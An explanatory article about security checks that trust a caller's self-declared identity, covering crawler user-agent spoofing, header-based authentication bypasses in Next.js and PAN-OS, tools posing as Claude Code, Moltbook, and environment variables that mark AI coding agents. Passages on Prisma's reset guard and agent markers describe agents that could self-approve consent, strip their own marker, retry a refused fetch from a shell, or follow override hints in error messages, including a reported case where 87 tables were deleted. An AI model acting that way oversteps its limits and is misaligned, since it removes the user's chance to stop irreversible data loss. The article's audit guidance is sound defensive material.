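# Safeguards that trust the caller's own claim about who or what it is

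## What it means to trust a caller's own claim

Many safeguards on the web and on ordinary computers decide what to allow based on a label the caller writes about itself. The caller is whatever sends a request or starts a program, such as a person's browser, a script, an AI agent, or a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically). For example, a site owner blocks every visitor that gives the name of an AI company's crawler. A command-line tool requires extra confirmation when a setting indicates that an AI agent is running it. A crawler fetches a site's robots.txt, a public file of requests about which pages to leave alone, and picks out the rules that apply to its own name. These safeguards work if the label is true, but they can't verify that from the label alone.

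### One request, line by line

A web request is a few lines of text. This one asks an invented shop for its price list:

```
GET /prices.html HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ClaudeBot/1.0)
From: crawler-admin@bots.example
Accept: text/html
```

The first two lines give the page and the site. A sender could write anything there, but a false entry would only get them the wrong page. The third line is the user-agent string, in which the client names its own software. Here the name is ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, though the real crawler's string is somewhat longer. The From line gives an email address for the person responsible for the robot, and the Accept line gives the format the client requests.

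The sender writes all five lines, and nothing in them proves that a request naming ClaudeBot comes from Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors scanning traffic on the internet, recorded scanners whose user-agent string matched the real ClaudeBot's character for character. The same software sent other requests to look for password files and cloud access keys. The scanners used the names of six AI crawlers and 824 network addresses, none of them in the ranges that the four impersonated companies publish. Over the same weeks, thousands of sessions under the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's own addresses, so the string alone could not show whether a request was really from Anthropic.

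The network address travels on the packets that carry the five lines, not in the lines themselves, and a sender can falsify it too. But the server replies to whatever address the packet gave, so a sender who gives a false one normally gets no reply, and a web connection needs a two-way exchange before the request is sent. This reasoning is from *Authentication Bypass by Spoofing*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. However, an attacker who can watch the traffic between the server and the false address can still read the reply, so MITRE recommends an address check as one part of an authentication scheme and advises against relying on it alone.

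RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard for web requests, describes the user-agent string as a way for servers to trace compatibility problems, work around the limits of particular browsers and count which software visits, not as a means of access control. The standard discourages programs from using one another's names. If a program does so anyway, the server may assume that its user wants pages made for the other program, so the name serves as a formatting preference. Servers should not use the From line for access control either, since anyone who observes the request can see the address in it. Access control has a separate mechanism, in which the server issues a challenge and the client answers with credentials.

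When a process starts a program, it gives the program a list of named values called environment variables. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's list. If a tool reads one of these variables to learn whether an AI agent is running it, the process that launched the tool could have set, changed or omitted that variable.

### Claims, proofs and the step between them

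Five terms need fixed meanings. For identification, authentication and authorisation the definitions here follow Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*.

- A claim is a statement about the caller's identity or nature that the caller supplies and the receiver has not checked. Example: the User-Agent line above.
- A proof is evidence of identity that a caller without the right key, address or credential cannot produce. Example: a cryptographic signature on the request that only the holder of Anthropic's private key could make.
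- Identification is the act of presenting a name so that a system can recognise someone and tell them apart from others. Example: typing a user name at a login screen.
- Authentication is the checking of a claim that someone or something has a given attribute. Example: comparing the password with the one on record for that user name.
- Authorisation is the granting of permission to use a resource. Example: letting the logged-in user read the payroll file but not change it.

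Shirey divides authentication into two steps. In the identification step, the caller presents the value it claims, and in the verification step, it presents evidence that binds the value to the caller. A safeguard that grants or refuses access based on a user-agent string skips verification and goes straight from identification to authorisation. The omission is easy to overlook because the code still looks like a check, since it reads a value, compares it with a list and branches on the result.

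Shirey also notes that authentication can concern any attribute a system recognises, not only identity. Such attributes include being automated, being an AI agent, and having a human at the keyboard. This matters because callers misstate these attributes for quite different reasons than they misstate their names.

### Posing as a favoured caller, and hiding a disfavoured trait

Some callers falsely claim to be a well-known crawler, such as Googlebot, to get past a site's filters. Site owners let these crawlers through because they want to appear in search results or in an AI system's answers. The scanners that GreyNoise recorded made this kind of false claim. Owners can counter it by requiring proof from anyone who uses the name and turning away callers who can't supply it. The real operator can prove its identity by connecting from a published address or by signing its requests. Requiring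 proof does little harm to ordinary visitors, since they do not call themselves Googlebot.

Other false claims amount to "I am not a bot", and callers rarely state them outright. Instead, a scraper gives the name of a common browser, or an agent starts a tool without the variable that would reveal it. When AI scrapers were overloading the Linux news site LWN, its editor, corbet (2025), wrote in *No user-agent = 403* that they "just pretend to be a desktop browser" and choose a name that blends in with other traffic. Corbet added that the user-agent string "really has nothing of value in it".

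Demanding proof of the stated name does not help here, because a scraper that calls itself Chrome is not using a name on the list of crawlers to verify, so the verification never runs. Nor can the owner ask visitors to prove they are not bots, since an honest visitor generally has no key or address that shows this. The owner must either infer what the client is from how it connects and behaves, which will misclassify some honest visitors and some bots, or require everyone who wants the resource, automated or not, to prove something they do have, such as an account or a payment.

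A site owner can face both problems in the same traffic. The six forged crawler names shared a software fingerprint, a pattern in the requests that hints at the program sending them. GreyNoise found that requests with this fingerprint used more than 1,500 different user-agent strings over 90 days, most of them the names of ordinary browsers. A fingerprint identifies software, not its operator, so several parties may have been involved. Even a site that verified every crawler name perfectly would have stopped only the requests that claimed to come from crawlers.

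### Why silence pays

Suppose a rule blocks every caller with an AI name in its user-agent string and admits everyone else. If two otherwise identical crawlers request the same page, the rule blocks the one that gives its true name and admits the one that gives a browser's name. Operators can easily change the name, so the rule restrains only those willing to be restrained and puts them at a disadvantage for being honest. It also makes the owner's figures misleading. If half of the declared crawlers switched to browser names, the log of blocked requests would show AI traffic falling by half while the load on the server stayed the same.

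An owner can try to reverse the incentive by offering declared crawlers a benefit, such as a faster route or a higher request limit, but if nobody checks the name, this encourages others to use it. Callers have a reason to hide a label that is penalized and to falsely claim one that is rewarded, so only a label that doesn't affect their treatment avoids both problems.

The best-known statement of the problem is a joke that Bellovin (2003) published on 1 April 2003, *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header*. It assigns the last spare bit in the header of every internet packet to mark malicious traffic. Attack programs must set this "evil bit" to 1, and harmless packets carry a 0. Firewalls must drop packets that have the bit set and, most relevant here, must not drop packets that lack it. In the section on security considerations, Bellovin warns with mock seriousness that the scheme depends on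 the bit being set correctly. Firewalls cannot do their job if it is missing, and they drop innocent traffic if it is set by mistake. That same morning, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system committed working support for the flag, and the notice circulated on NANOG (2003), a mailing list of network operators. According to Wikipedia's *Evil bit*, people now use the phrase for technical fixes that need the willing participation of malicious actors.

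### The case for claims

The comparison with the evil bit is unfair to most labels in actual use. Bellovin's flag depends on attackers, who have every reason not to set it. The name in a crawler's request usually depends on a company with customers, lawyers and a reputation, and such companies often do tell the truth. Anthropic's real crawler gives its name, and in GreyNoise's measurements it requested robots.txt more often than any other path, 12 per cent of its traffic. (Fetching the rules is not the same as obeying them, but a crawler that never fetches them has little chance of doing so.)

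Claims are also easy to make, because a line of text needs no keys, registration or agreement between the parties, and it works with unfamiliar software. Proof takes more work, and requiring it from every visitor would make the web less private, including for people who have done nothing wrong. The standard instead advises clients to limit the detail in the user-agent string, so that sites cannot use it to pick out individuals, and not to send a From address unless the user has set one up.

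A caller's own claim can also help with accidents, where nobody is trying to evade a safeguard. If a crawler gets stuck in a loop and floods a small site, a contact address in the request lets the site's owner write to the person who can stop it. This is why the RFC Editor's standard recommends that robots send one. An AI agent might run a tool that waits forever for a keypress, or one that deletes files after the agent answers a prompt too readily. If the tool can detect that an agent is present, its developer can make it exit with an error or default to a dry run. The agent's operator wants this as much as the developer does, and has no motive to hide that the caller is an agent. Cryptographic proof of the claim would add expense in these cases and prevent hardly any further harm.

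An old protocol shows the limits of trusting a caller's own claim. *Authentication Service* (StJohns, 1984) described a way for a server to ask the computer at the other end of a connection which of its users had opened it. The reply was just a user name. StJohns wanted to avoid having to identify himself before a file transfer, and he suggested that file servers could also use the reply for access checks. His 1993 revision, *Identification Protocol* (published under the spelling St. Johns), dropped "authentication" from the title. It warned that the reply deserves at most as much trust as the machine that gives it or the organisation that runs the machine. For example, a user of a PC in an open lab could make it return any name. The revision strongly discouraged using the protocol for anything beyond auditing.

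Chat networks still found the unproved names useful. According to *Identification vs. Authentication*, in the documentation for oidentd, a server for the protocol, chat operators use the names to remove one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same host or network. This works because the name normally comes from the host's administrator, who wants the other users to stay connected and so benefits from answering accurately. An abuser who runs the host has no such reason to be accurate, so the name is worthless in that case.

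### Signal or barrier

A claim is about as reliable as the caller's interest in its being true. It can therefore serve as a cooperation signal, often a very good one, which helps a willing caller do what both sides want. But a claim cannot serve as a barrier against a caller who would rather get through, however carefully the owner compiles the list of names.

The same line of code can use a caller's label as a signal or as a barrier, so reading the code does not show which it is. It is more useful to ask what a caller would get by giving a false label. If a browser gives the wrong name and receives a page laid out for a different browser, the label was a signal, and the false name hurts the caller. If a scraper gives the wrong name and receives articles that the publisher meant to withhold, the publisher was using the label as a barrier, perhaps without having decided to.

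Claim checks can stop careless callers, since plenty of unwanted traffic comes under its true name, and some people defend them as an easy extra layer in front of a real control. St. Johns nevertheless advised against using the protocol's replies for access decisions, even alongside other methods, because doing so may weaken a host's normal security. St. Johns doesn't explain how, but the most likely reason is that administrators who see one check in place put less effort into the next. The extra layer does no harm if the control behind it would be adequate alone, which an owner can test by switching the layer off.

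### The mistake in the catalogue of weaknesses

Security engineers have long classed a safeguard that relies on the caller's own claim as a defect. Two entries in MITRE's numbered catalogue of flaw types describe this defect. CWE-290, *Authentication Bypass by Spoofing*, dates from 2006 and concerns authentication schemes that an outsider can satisfy by pretending to be someone else. One of its examples is a program that treats a user as authenticated whenever the connecting address matches an approved one.

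CWE-807, MITRE's *Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision*, followed in 2010. It describes a protection mechanism that relies on the existence or value of an input that an untrusted party can change to bypass the mechanism. Because it includes existence, the definition also covers hidden traits, since a check that looks for a telltale variable fails when the variable is absent. MITRE lists environment variables among the inputs that developers wrongly assume nobody can modify, and request headers among those to examine in any design. In one of its examples, a medical records application sets a cookie called "authenticated" after a correct login, with a two-hour expiry. Because the programmer assumed that only the login page could create the cookie, the application shows patient histories to any browser that sends it.

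The flaw is well known and still occurs. CWE-807 ranked sixth in the 2010 "Top 25" list of dangerous weaknesses, and MITRE rates its likelihood of exploitation as high. In mid-2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public vulnerability database, listed 222 vulnerabilities under it, including one from 2025 that let any user of a blogging program change their own role to administrator. That count probably misses most of the safeguards discussed here, because vulnerability records mainly describe published software and seldom cover a site owner's private rule about crawler names.

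MITRE recommends keeping state information and sensitive data, such as the record of who has logged in, only on the server, and redesigning the system where possible so that security decisions do not depend on submitted inputs. Where the client must hold the information, the server should attach a message authentication code, a checksum computed with a secret key, so that it can detect any alteration. The code can verify only values that the server issued. When a crawler visits a site for the first time, the site has not yet issued it any values, so any proof of the crawler's claim has to come from its operator.

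## Finding the safeguards that rest on a claim

An audit that looks for claims used as barriers has to record more than the code. For each control, the auditor answers five questions:

1. Which signal does the control read?
2. Who can write that signal?
3. What happens when the signal is missing?
4. What happens when it is false?
5. What would a caller gain by a false claim?

Suppose the shop from the earlier example limits each visitor to 60 requests a minute but exempts any client that calls itself Googlebot. The control reads the user-agent string, which any sender can write. If the string is missing, the ordinary limit applies, which does no harm. If it is false, a stranger gets the exemption and can copy the whole catalogue in an afternoon. By contrast, a rule that blocks AI names lets through a request with no name. The audit therefore treats missing and false signals separately.

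These controls are rarely all in one place. They can be in source code that reads environment variables or request headers, in robots.txt, in API settings, or in the filtering rules of a content delivery network or bot-management service that screens requests for the site. Purchased frameworks and appliances can contain them too. Answering the third and fourth questions usually requires testing a copy of the system, because documentation tends to cover only the case where the signal is present and true.

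The table gives typical answers for five common signals. Real controls vary, most of all in the "missing" column, where the answer depends on whether a rule lists the callers to refuse or those to admit.

| Signal and typical control | Who can write it | If missing | If false | What a false claim gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable: a tool asks for confirmation if it finds an agent's variable | Any process that starts the tool, including an agent with a shell | The tool assumes a person is present and skips the confirmation | An agent passes for a person, or a person gets the stricter treatment | A run without interruptions, at the risk of an unconfirmed deletion |
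| User-agent string: a site blocks AI crawlers or favours search crawlers | The client software, its operator, or a proxy along the way | A block list admits the caller; an allow list refuses it | The site applies another client's rules | Withheld pages, or a higher request limit |
| Other request headers: an application skips a check that an earlier component has supposedly done | Any caller, unless an outer server removes the header | The check runs | The check does not run | Whatever the check protected, up to administrator rights |
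| Robots.txt name: a crawler picks out the rules for its own name | The crawler's operator | The crawler uses the general rules, or none | The crawler follows rules meant for another | An excuse to fetch pages; the file itself blocks nothing |
| Client name sent to a programming interface: a provider reserves a cheap plan for its own software | Any software that holds the customer's credentials | The provider refuses the request or charges the normal price | Other software gets the cheap plan | The difference in price |

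### Can an AI agent set this?

The answer depends much more on the agent's tools than on how capable its model is. Different components of an agent write different parts of a request. The model produces text, including instructions to run a tool. The software around the model, often called a harness, runs the tool and adds details that the model may never see, such as a default user-agent string. The operator, the person or company running the agent, configures the harness and can change those defaults. An intermediary can then add, replace or delete headers before the request reaches the site's own server.

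If the agent has a shell (a text interface for running programs), the model can set nearly every signal in the table. It can start a program with changed environment variables, set the headers of a web request, or write a small crawler and choose which name the crawler looks for in robots.txt. An agent with only an HTTP library (code for making web requests) can set the headers but not the environment variables of other programs.

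A hosted fetch tool lets the model do much less. The model supplies an address, and the tool operator's server builds the request with a user-agent string that the operator set in advance. The model cannot change that string, so the claim it contains is the operator's, but the site still has not checked it.

Many agents have both a fetch tool and a shell. If a site refuses the fetch tool, the agent may try again from the shell, where the request carries a library's default name. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the site. An auditor should therefore answer the question for the most permissive tool the agent has.

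Signals also go missing by accident. A harness may set an environment variable to mark the commands its agent runs, but a program inside a container, or one started by a background service that was already running, normally doesn't inherit it. A tool that checks for the variable then treats the agent as a person.

An intermediary can make a header trustworthy if it deletes any copy that arrives from outside and writes its own. The site's server must also refuse connections that bypass the intermediary. If either condition fails, an outside caller can write the header, which is then only the caller's own claim.

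### Headers that switched off a check

Next.js, Vercel's framework for building web applications, used a header of this kind to prevent an endless loop. Its applications can run code called middleware on each request before the framework produces a page. Middleware sometimes requests something from the same application, which could trigger the middleware again. The header, meant for internal use, indicated that the middleware had already run. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that the middleware and the page ran in separate processes and needed some way to pass this message. But the server also accepted the header from outside, so a stranger could send it and skip the middleware, along with any permission check the developer had put there.

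INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), a Spanish government record, gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The framework accepted a caller's claim through a header that Vercel had not documented. Developers of the affected applications had not chosen this behavior and would probably have missed it in an audit of their own code.

Outsiders could use the header against applications that owners ran on their own servers, but not against those on Vercel, Netlify and Cloudflare Workers, which handle routing in a separate system. Vercel calls its own protection incidental, so the audit has to cover each deployment as well as the program.

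Vercel's patch validates the header and removes it if validation fails. Owners who could not upgrade could strip the header before it reached the application. Vercel also advises against using middleware as the only protection for a page. If an application also checked permissions when it fetched the data, that check would still have applied.

A similar flaw affected PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. The company's advisory, *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* (2024), warned that anyone who could reach the management web interface could gain administrator rights without logging in. The advisory does not explain how, but Gatewatcher's *CVE-2024-0012/CVE-2024-9474 PanOS Authentication Bypass / Command injection*, which draws on an analysis by the security firm watchTowr, traces the bypass to a request header that the software failed to sanitise.

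Palo Alto Networks discovered the flaw because attackers were already using it. In November 2024 SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The Shadowserver Foundation's scans still found more than 6,600 addresses with an exposed management interface, down from 11,000 a week earlier.

The maker scored the flaw at 9.3 if anyone on the internet could reach the interface, and at 5.9 if only one dedicated internal machine could. Restricting access left the faulty check in place but meant that far fewer people could send it a false header. An auditor answering the second question should therefore record both who can reach the control and what they could send.

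A search of vulnerability records could easily miss both cases, because neither is classed under reliance on untrusted inputs, the catalogue entry that describes what went wrong. INCIBE classes the Next.js flaw as improper authorisation, and Palo Alto Networks classes its own flaw as missing authentication.

### A real account with a false client name

The header flaws let strangers in, whereas the tools that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for paying customers with valid accounts and misstated only the name of the software.

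Customers could use Claude Code for a flat monthly fee of up to $200, but they were supposed to pay for use through other software by the amount of text processed. In January 2026 VentureBeat reported that third-party coding tools such as OpenCode connected through customers' subscriptions and sent headers identifying themselves as Claude Code. Customers saved the difference in price. One Hacker News user wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at the metered rate, and an agent left running overnight would cost still more.

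Anthropic blocked the imitators that month. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Shihipar said outside harnesses cause bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic cannot diagnose. Many developers suspected that the real reason was cost, though both reasons could be true. The abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began to reverse those bans.

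Mistakes like this are hard to avoid because signing in proves which account is calling but not which program. A secret key inside Claude Code would not reliably identify the program, since customers run it on their own computers and a determined customer could extract the key. The provider has to infer the program from other evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

Anthropic also changed its subscription terms for outside tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported in April that subscriptions would no longer cover tools such as OpenClaw, an agent framework, and that their users would have to pay separately. A month later, the company let outside tools back onto paid plans with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The credit gave tools that identified themselves truthfully part of the access available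 by posing as Claude Code. A tool that posed as Claude Code could presumably still draw on the main allowance, so some incentive for the deception remained.

Anthropic's written rules prohibit more than a header check can block. Its current terms for Claude Code reserve subscription sign-in for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications and direct developers to use API keys, which are secret strings that identify the account to charge. Developers may not route requests through their users' subscriptions. These terms give Anthropic grounds to act against an imitator, but only after Anthropic has detected it.

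### A network for agents that could not recognise them

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, admitted only AI agents, so it had to guard against people claiming to be AIs. They had several reasons to do this, including promoting cryptocurrencies and producing screenshots that would spread.

According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents registered with an API key and could optionally link to a human operator. The key identified an account, but it could not show whether a model or a person had written a post. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from "just a human with a script". Its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 each. For a time, a misconfigured database also exposed the keys, so they did not reliably identify accounts.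 Moltbook fixed this within hours of Wiz's report.

Moltbook did let owners verify an account by posting a message on Twitter to link it. Gizmodo reported that just over 16,000 of the 1.5 million accounts had been verified this way. Such a post shows that somebody controls a Twitter account, but Moltbook's rule depended on a different fact.

In early February Moltbook added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a caller must solve before posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve it by hand and a script can send it to a language model. The puzzle therefore does not separate people from agents. It may make bulk posting more expensive, which would have been useful on 31 January, when a spam campaign produced 4,999 posts in one minute.

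The site could not check whether an account was acting autonomously, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer it from the timing of posts. The OpenClaw agents on the site woke on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and so should post at regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. An account that posts almost exactly every four hours scores close to 0, and one with very erratic timing scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

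Li tested this using the security breach, which took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Afterwards, the agents' operators had to set up their access again by hand. If people were watching the irregular accounts, those accounts should have returned first. They did, making up 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, well above their share overall.

The test is evidence that people were attending to the irregular accounts, but weaker evidence about the regular ones, because a simple script on a timer would be classified as autonomous with no AI involved. Li also found no significant association between timing and either the content of the posts or the owners' Twitter profiles, so the shutdown is the main evidence for the classification.

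Neither better measurement nor any proof can settle whether a post is an agent's, because nobody has defined what would count. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that "there's definitely no definition for an authentic AI". For example, if an owner dictates the argument and a model writes the sentences, it is unclear whether the post counts as the agent's.

Ownership is easier to define and check. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, and a Meta executive praised Moltbook on these grounds. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message that describes a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". The message describes what the registry should do, and the earlier figures suggest that most accounts fell well short of it.

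### Which findings to deal with first

A large organisation may find dozens of controls that rest on a claim, many of them harmless. Two considerations give a workable order. What a caller would gain by a false claim predicts how often callers will make one, and how far the owner can reverse the harm determines what each success costs. The findings then rank as follows:

1. The gain is large and the harm is irreversible.
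2. The gain is small but the harm is irreversible.
3. The gain is large but the harm is reversible.
4. The gain is small and the harm is reversible.

Irreversible harm that offers a liar little gain ranks above reversible harm that attracts many liars, because irreversible harm can also happen by accident. An agent might wipe a production database because a variable was missing, and one such accident can cause permanent loss. Prisma, a database toolkit, has a guard against this. The order is only a default. If a reversible harm happens thousands of times a day, the amount of repair work may justify moving it up.

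The PAN-OS flaw belongs at the top. It gave attackers administrator rights over a security device, and Palo Alto Networks tells customers who find signs of an attack to take the device offline and contact support for a special factory reset. The reset can restore the firewall, but it cannot recover information that has already left the network. The rank of the Next.js flaw depends on what the middleware protected. The flaw ranks with PAN-OS if the middleware guarded customer records, but it can wait if the middleware only chose a page's language.

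A block on training crawlers often ranks higher than the publisher expects, because the publisher cannot recall articles once someone has copied them. The imitation of Claude Code ranks lower, in third place. The gain was large and many people pursued it, but the main loss was revenue, which Anthropic could limit by blocking the tools or changing the price.

Moltbook is harder to rank. Moderators can delete a false agent's posts, which suggests a low rank, but deleting a post would not undo what another agent had already done in response. 10a Labs classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to make other agents reveal credentials or run commands on their owners' computers. It did not measure whether any agent complied. Because such harm could be permanent, the auditor should rank a control by the worst thing a caller could do once inside.

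## Environment variables that say an agent is running the program

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex do much of their work by running commands on a developer's computer. Many of them set an environment variable to show that an agent is running the command, and a growing number of command-line tools check for it. Most of these tools only change how they print their results, but a few use the variable as a safeguard and refuse to do something dangerous when it is set.

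### How the marker reaches a program

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the test script runs a database tool. The marker travels as follows:

1. The developer starts Claude Code from a terminal, and Claude Code receives a copy of the terminal's variables.
2. Claude Code adds the values in its settings files. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a value from a settings file normally replaces one of the same name from the terminal.
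3. The model asks to run the test script. Claude Code starts a shell for it, with the variable CLAUDECODE set to 1.
4. The shell starts the test script and gives it a copy of the list.
5. The script starts the database tool with another copy. The tool finds CLAUDECODE=1 and treats its caller as an agent.

Each process can change or remove environment variables in the copy it passes to the programs it starts, so an agent with a shell controls the variable that identifies it as an agent. The database tool receives only the final list, with no record of who set each value.

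A process cannot use its copy of the variables to change those of the process that started it, however, which makes some variables harder for an agent to change. Claude Code has several variables that turn off its checks on deleting important directories. Anthropic tells users to set these in the environment that launches Claude Code, because the program ignores them in a settings file. An agent therefore can't disable the checks by editing a project's settings during a session. It might still edit the terminal's startup file, which would take effect at the next launch.

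Even if nobody has tampered with the marker, its presence doesn't show that a model decided to run the command. Claude Code sets CLAUDECODE for the commands its model chooses, but also for hooks, which are scripts the developer has set to run automatically at certain moments. Editor extensions set it in the editor's built-in terminal, where a person may be typing. Anthropic has added a narrower variable that the extensions don't set, but hooks still receive it.

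### Detection libraries and two rival names

Build servers, which test software automatically, have long set a variable called CI so that scripts don't wait for a keypress. Agents had no shared equivalent. ianlet's *Proposal* on GitHub asked agents to set AGENT=1, but left open whether AI_AGENT would be a better name and whether agents should also set CI. Vercel promotes AI_AGENT, set to the tool's name. The open-source agent goose adopted AGENT=goose in February 2026. In *feat*, the code change that added it, sw-square (2026) complained of having to check for each agent's own variable in a personal configuration file.

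Detection libraries do this checking for developers. Vercel's detect-agent reads AI_AGENT and a list of tool-specific variables in a fixed order of priority. It inspired the detector from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The detector's source code (Hugging Face, 2026) checks AI_AGENT first and then AGENT. If either contains any text, the detector stops and returns the agent's name, or "unknown" if it does not recognise the name. If both are empty, it tries 17 tool-specific rules and returns the first match.

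*is-ai-agent*, a library for the programming language Rust, uses a different order. It accepts AGENT or AI_AGENT at the start only if the value names one of 30 known agents. Next it tries the tool-specific variables, then looks for a directory that identifies the agent Devin. A bare AGENT=1 counts only as a last resort. The two detectors can therefore disagree about the same process:

| Variables set | Result from is-ai-agent | Result from Hugging Face's detector |
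|---|---|---|
| CLAUDECODE=1 | Claude Code | Claude Code |
| AGENT=1 and OPENCODE=1 | OpenCode | Unknown agent |
| AI_AGENT=goose@1.2.3 | goose | Unknown agent |
| GEMINI_CLI=1 and QWEN_CODE=1 | Qwen Code | Gemini CLI |

The last row occurs because Qwen Code is based on the code of Google's Gemini CLI and still sets that program's variable. Another agent, Amp, sets CLAUDECODE for compatibility. In both cases the variable identifies the wrong agent, though nobody intended to deceive. Hugging Face's rules also count AGENT=0 as an agent, because they accept any text as the variable's value.

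These errors matter little when a tool is only choosing an output format. *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a command-line tool that gives people a shortened table and agents the complete records. The tool also copies the agent's name, still unchecked, into the user-agent string of its web requests. Hugging Face used these strings to count 39,500 users of Claude Code and 34,800 of Codex between April and early June 2026.

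Such counts miss any agent whose marker is missing, and they can include people. In Hugging Face's public registry, the marker for the agent in Warp, a terminal program, is a variable containing the terminal's name. That variable has the same value when a person is typing.

Some library makers warn developers not to use detection for anything stricter. *AI Agent Detection*, from the documentation for the command-line framework Gunshi, says detection is "not a security boundary" because callers can falsify the variables. *agenthint*, a similar library, rules out using its results for authorisation or policy enforcement. Both libraries present detection as a cooperation signal rather than a barrier, in the terms used earlier.

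### Prisma's guard against resetting a database

Prisma, the database toolkit mentioned in the ranking of audit findings, went further by adding a guard to its reset command for when an agent runs it. The command deletes a database and builds an empty one with the same structure. Developers use it to start afresh during development, and a "force" option skips the usual confirmation. In August 2025, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (Burk, 2025) announced the guard, which recognised Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit, among others.

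The documentation from Prisma for version 7 sets out the steps. Say an agent in Cursor runs a forced reset:

1. Prisma's program detects Cursor and refuses.
2. The error message tells the agent to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do, and warn that the loss is permanent.
3. The agent finds out whether the database is for development or production and asks for explicit consent.
4. If the user agrees, the agent sets a consent variable and runs the command again.
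5. Prisma's program finds the variable and deletes the data.

The guard depends on Cursor's claim that an agent is running the command and the agent's claim that the user has agreed. Prisma's program never communicates with the user, so it receives the same input whether the agent asked for consent or set the consent variable without asking because it decided the original request implied consent. Without Cursor's claim, the forced reset runs immediately.

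The guard can still prevent accidents. An agent may try to reset a database because two changes conflict and emptying the database would resolve the conflict. The refusal interrupts the agent and gives it a reason to ask the user, who can say no after learning that the target is the production database. This works as long as the agent reports the question honestly and waits for the answer.

Prisma's own advice reflects this dependence. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026), a Prisma blog post published in July 2026 and updated in October, offers rules for developers to paste into the file of standing instructions that many agents read. Under one rule, the agent must "surface Prisma's guardrail prompt to me, never self-approve it", even for a throwaway database that it created for the task. Sundarani does not explain why the rule is so strict,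 but one good reason is that an agent can be wrong about which database it is connected to.

The agent may ignore the instruction because, as Sundarani writes, "a rules file is prose, not enforcement". The guard also covers only Prisma's own commands, so an agent with the database password can delete the same tables through any other database program.

A second Prisma post, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), is more critical of warnings in general. It argues that agents often override a protection because the error message includes instructions for doing so, and the agent "does what the error says". It cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables, after a configuration file had pointed at the production database. Hugging Face's tool follows the pattern Madden criticises, because when it refuses an agent's attempt to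 delete a repository, it names the option that skips confirmation. Prisma's guard also names the variable that lets the command through, but it instructs the agent to ask first.

Prisma 8, the current version, has no reset command. Each database records the version of its structure, and a migration, which is a scripted change to that structure, runs only if the recorded version matches the one it was written to start from. This check is the same whether a person or an agent runs the migration. It would stop many changes aimed at the wrong database, but not when the wrong database is at the same version as the right one. Madden is promoting a product here, but concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly.

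### Missing, mistaken and unwanted markers

Markers can also fail when every agent behaves well. In *Cursor CLI is not setting CURSOR_AGENT=1 environment variable while executing bash commands*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reported that release 2025.08.27, which carries the date Prisma announced its guard, had stopped setting the variable. A staff member replied that someone had removed it by accident and that it would return in the next update. Until then, any guard that relied on the variable would have treated the agent as a person.

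A later version of Cursor's editor made the opposite mistake. In *Cursor sets `CI=1` in recent versions*, users found that version 2.3.41, from January 2026, set this variable, which falsely signaled that programs were running on a build server. One team's tests failed because they switched to a configuration that existed only on its real build servers. Another user spent several days finding the cause. Cursor's staff agreed that the editor should not set the variable and promised a fix. Meanwhile, one user wrote a few lines of code that cleared the false `CI` value if Cursor's own marker was present. This was a good use of a marker because everyone involved wanted it to be accurate.

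Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.41 of Claude Code added a guard against starting the program inside another Claude Code session. According to the error message, nested sessions share resources and would crash. The guard checked for CLAUDECODE, an environment variable that every script started from a session inherits, so it also blocked scripts that had good reason to call the program. *Unset Claudecode Nested Cli*, a developer's working note, describes three hooks that used Claude to review code, write a changelog and extract notes, all of which stopped producing output without showing an error message.

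Version 2.1.47 exempted harmless commands, such as the one that checks an installation. According to Anthropic's current documentation, nested sessions run but are left out of the session history, so the general refusal seems to have been removed. By then, developers had learned to remove the marker. The working note recommends doing so in every such script, and Inkeep's *Nested Claude Code*, a set of instructions for agents, has Claude Code start its child sessions without the markers. If a script removes the marker for one call and does not restore it, every program it starts afterwards also runs without it, including any that would have required confirmation before deleting something.

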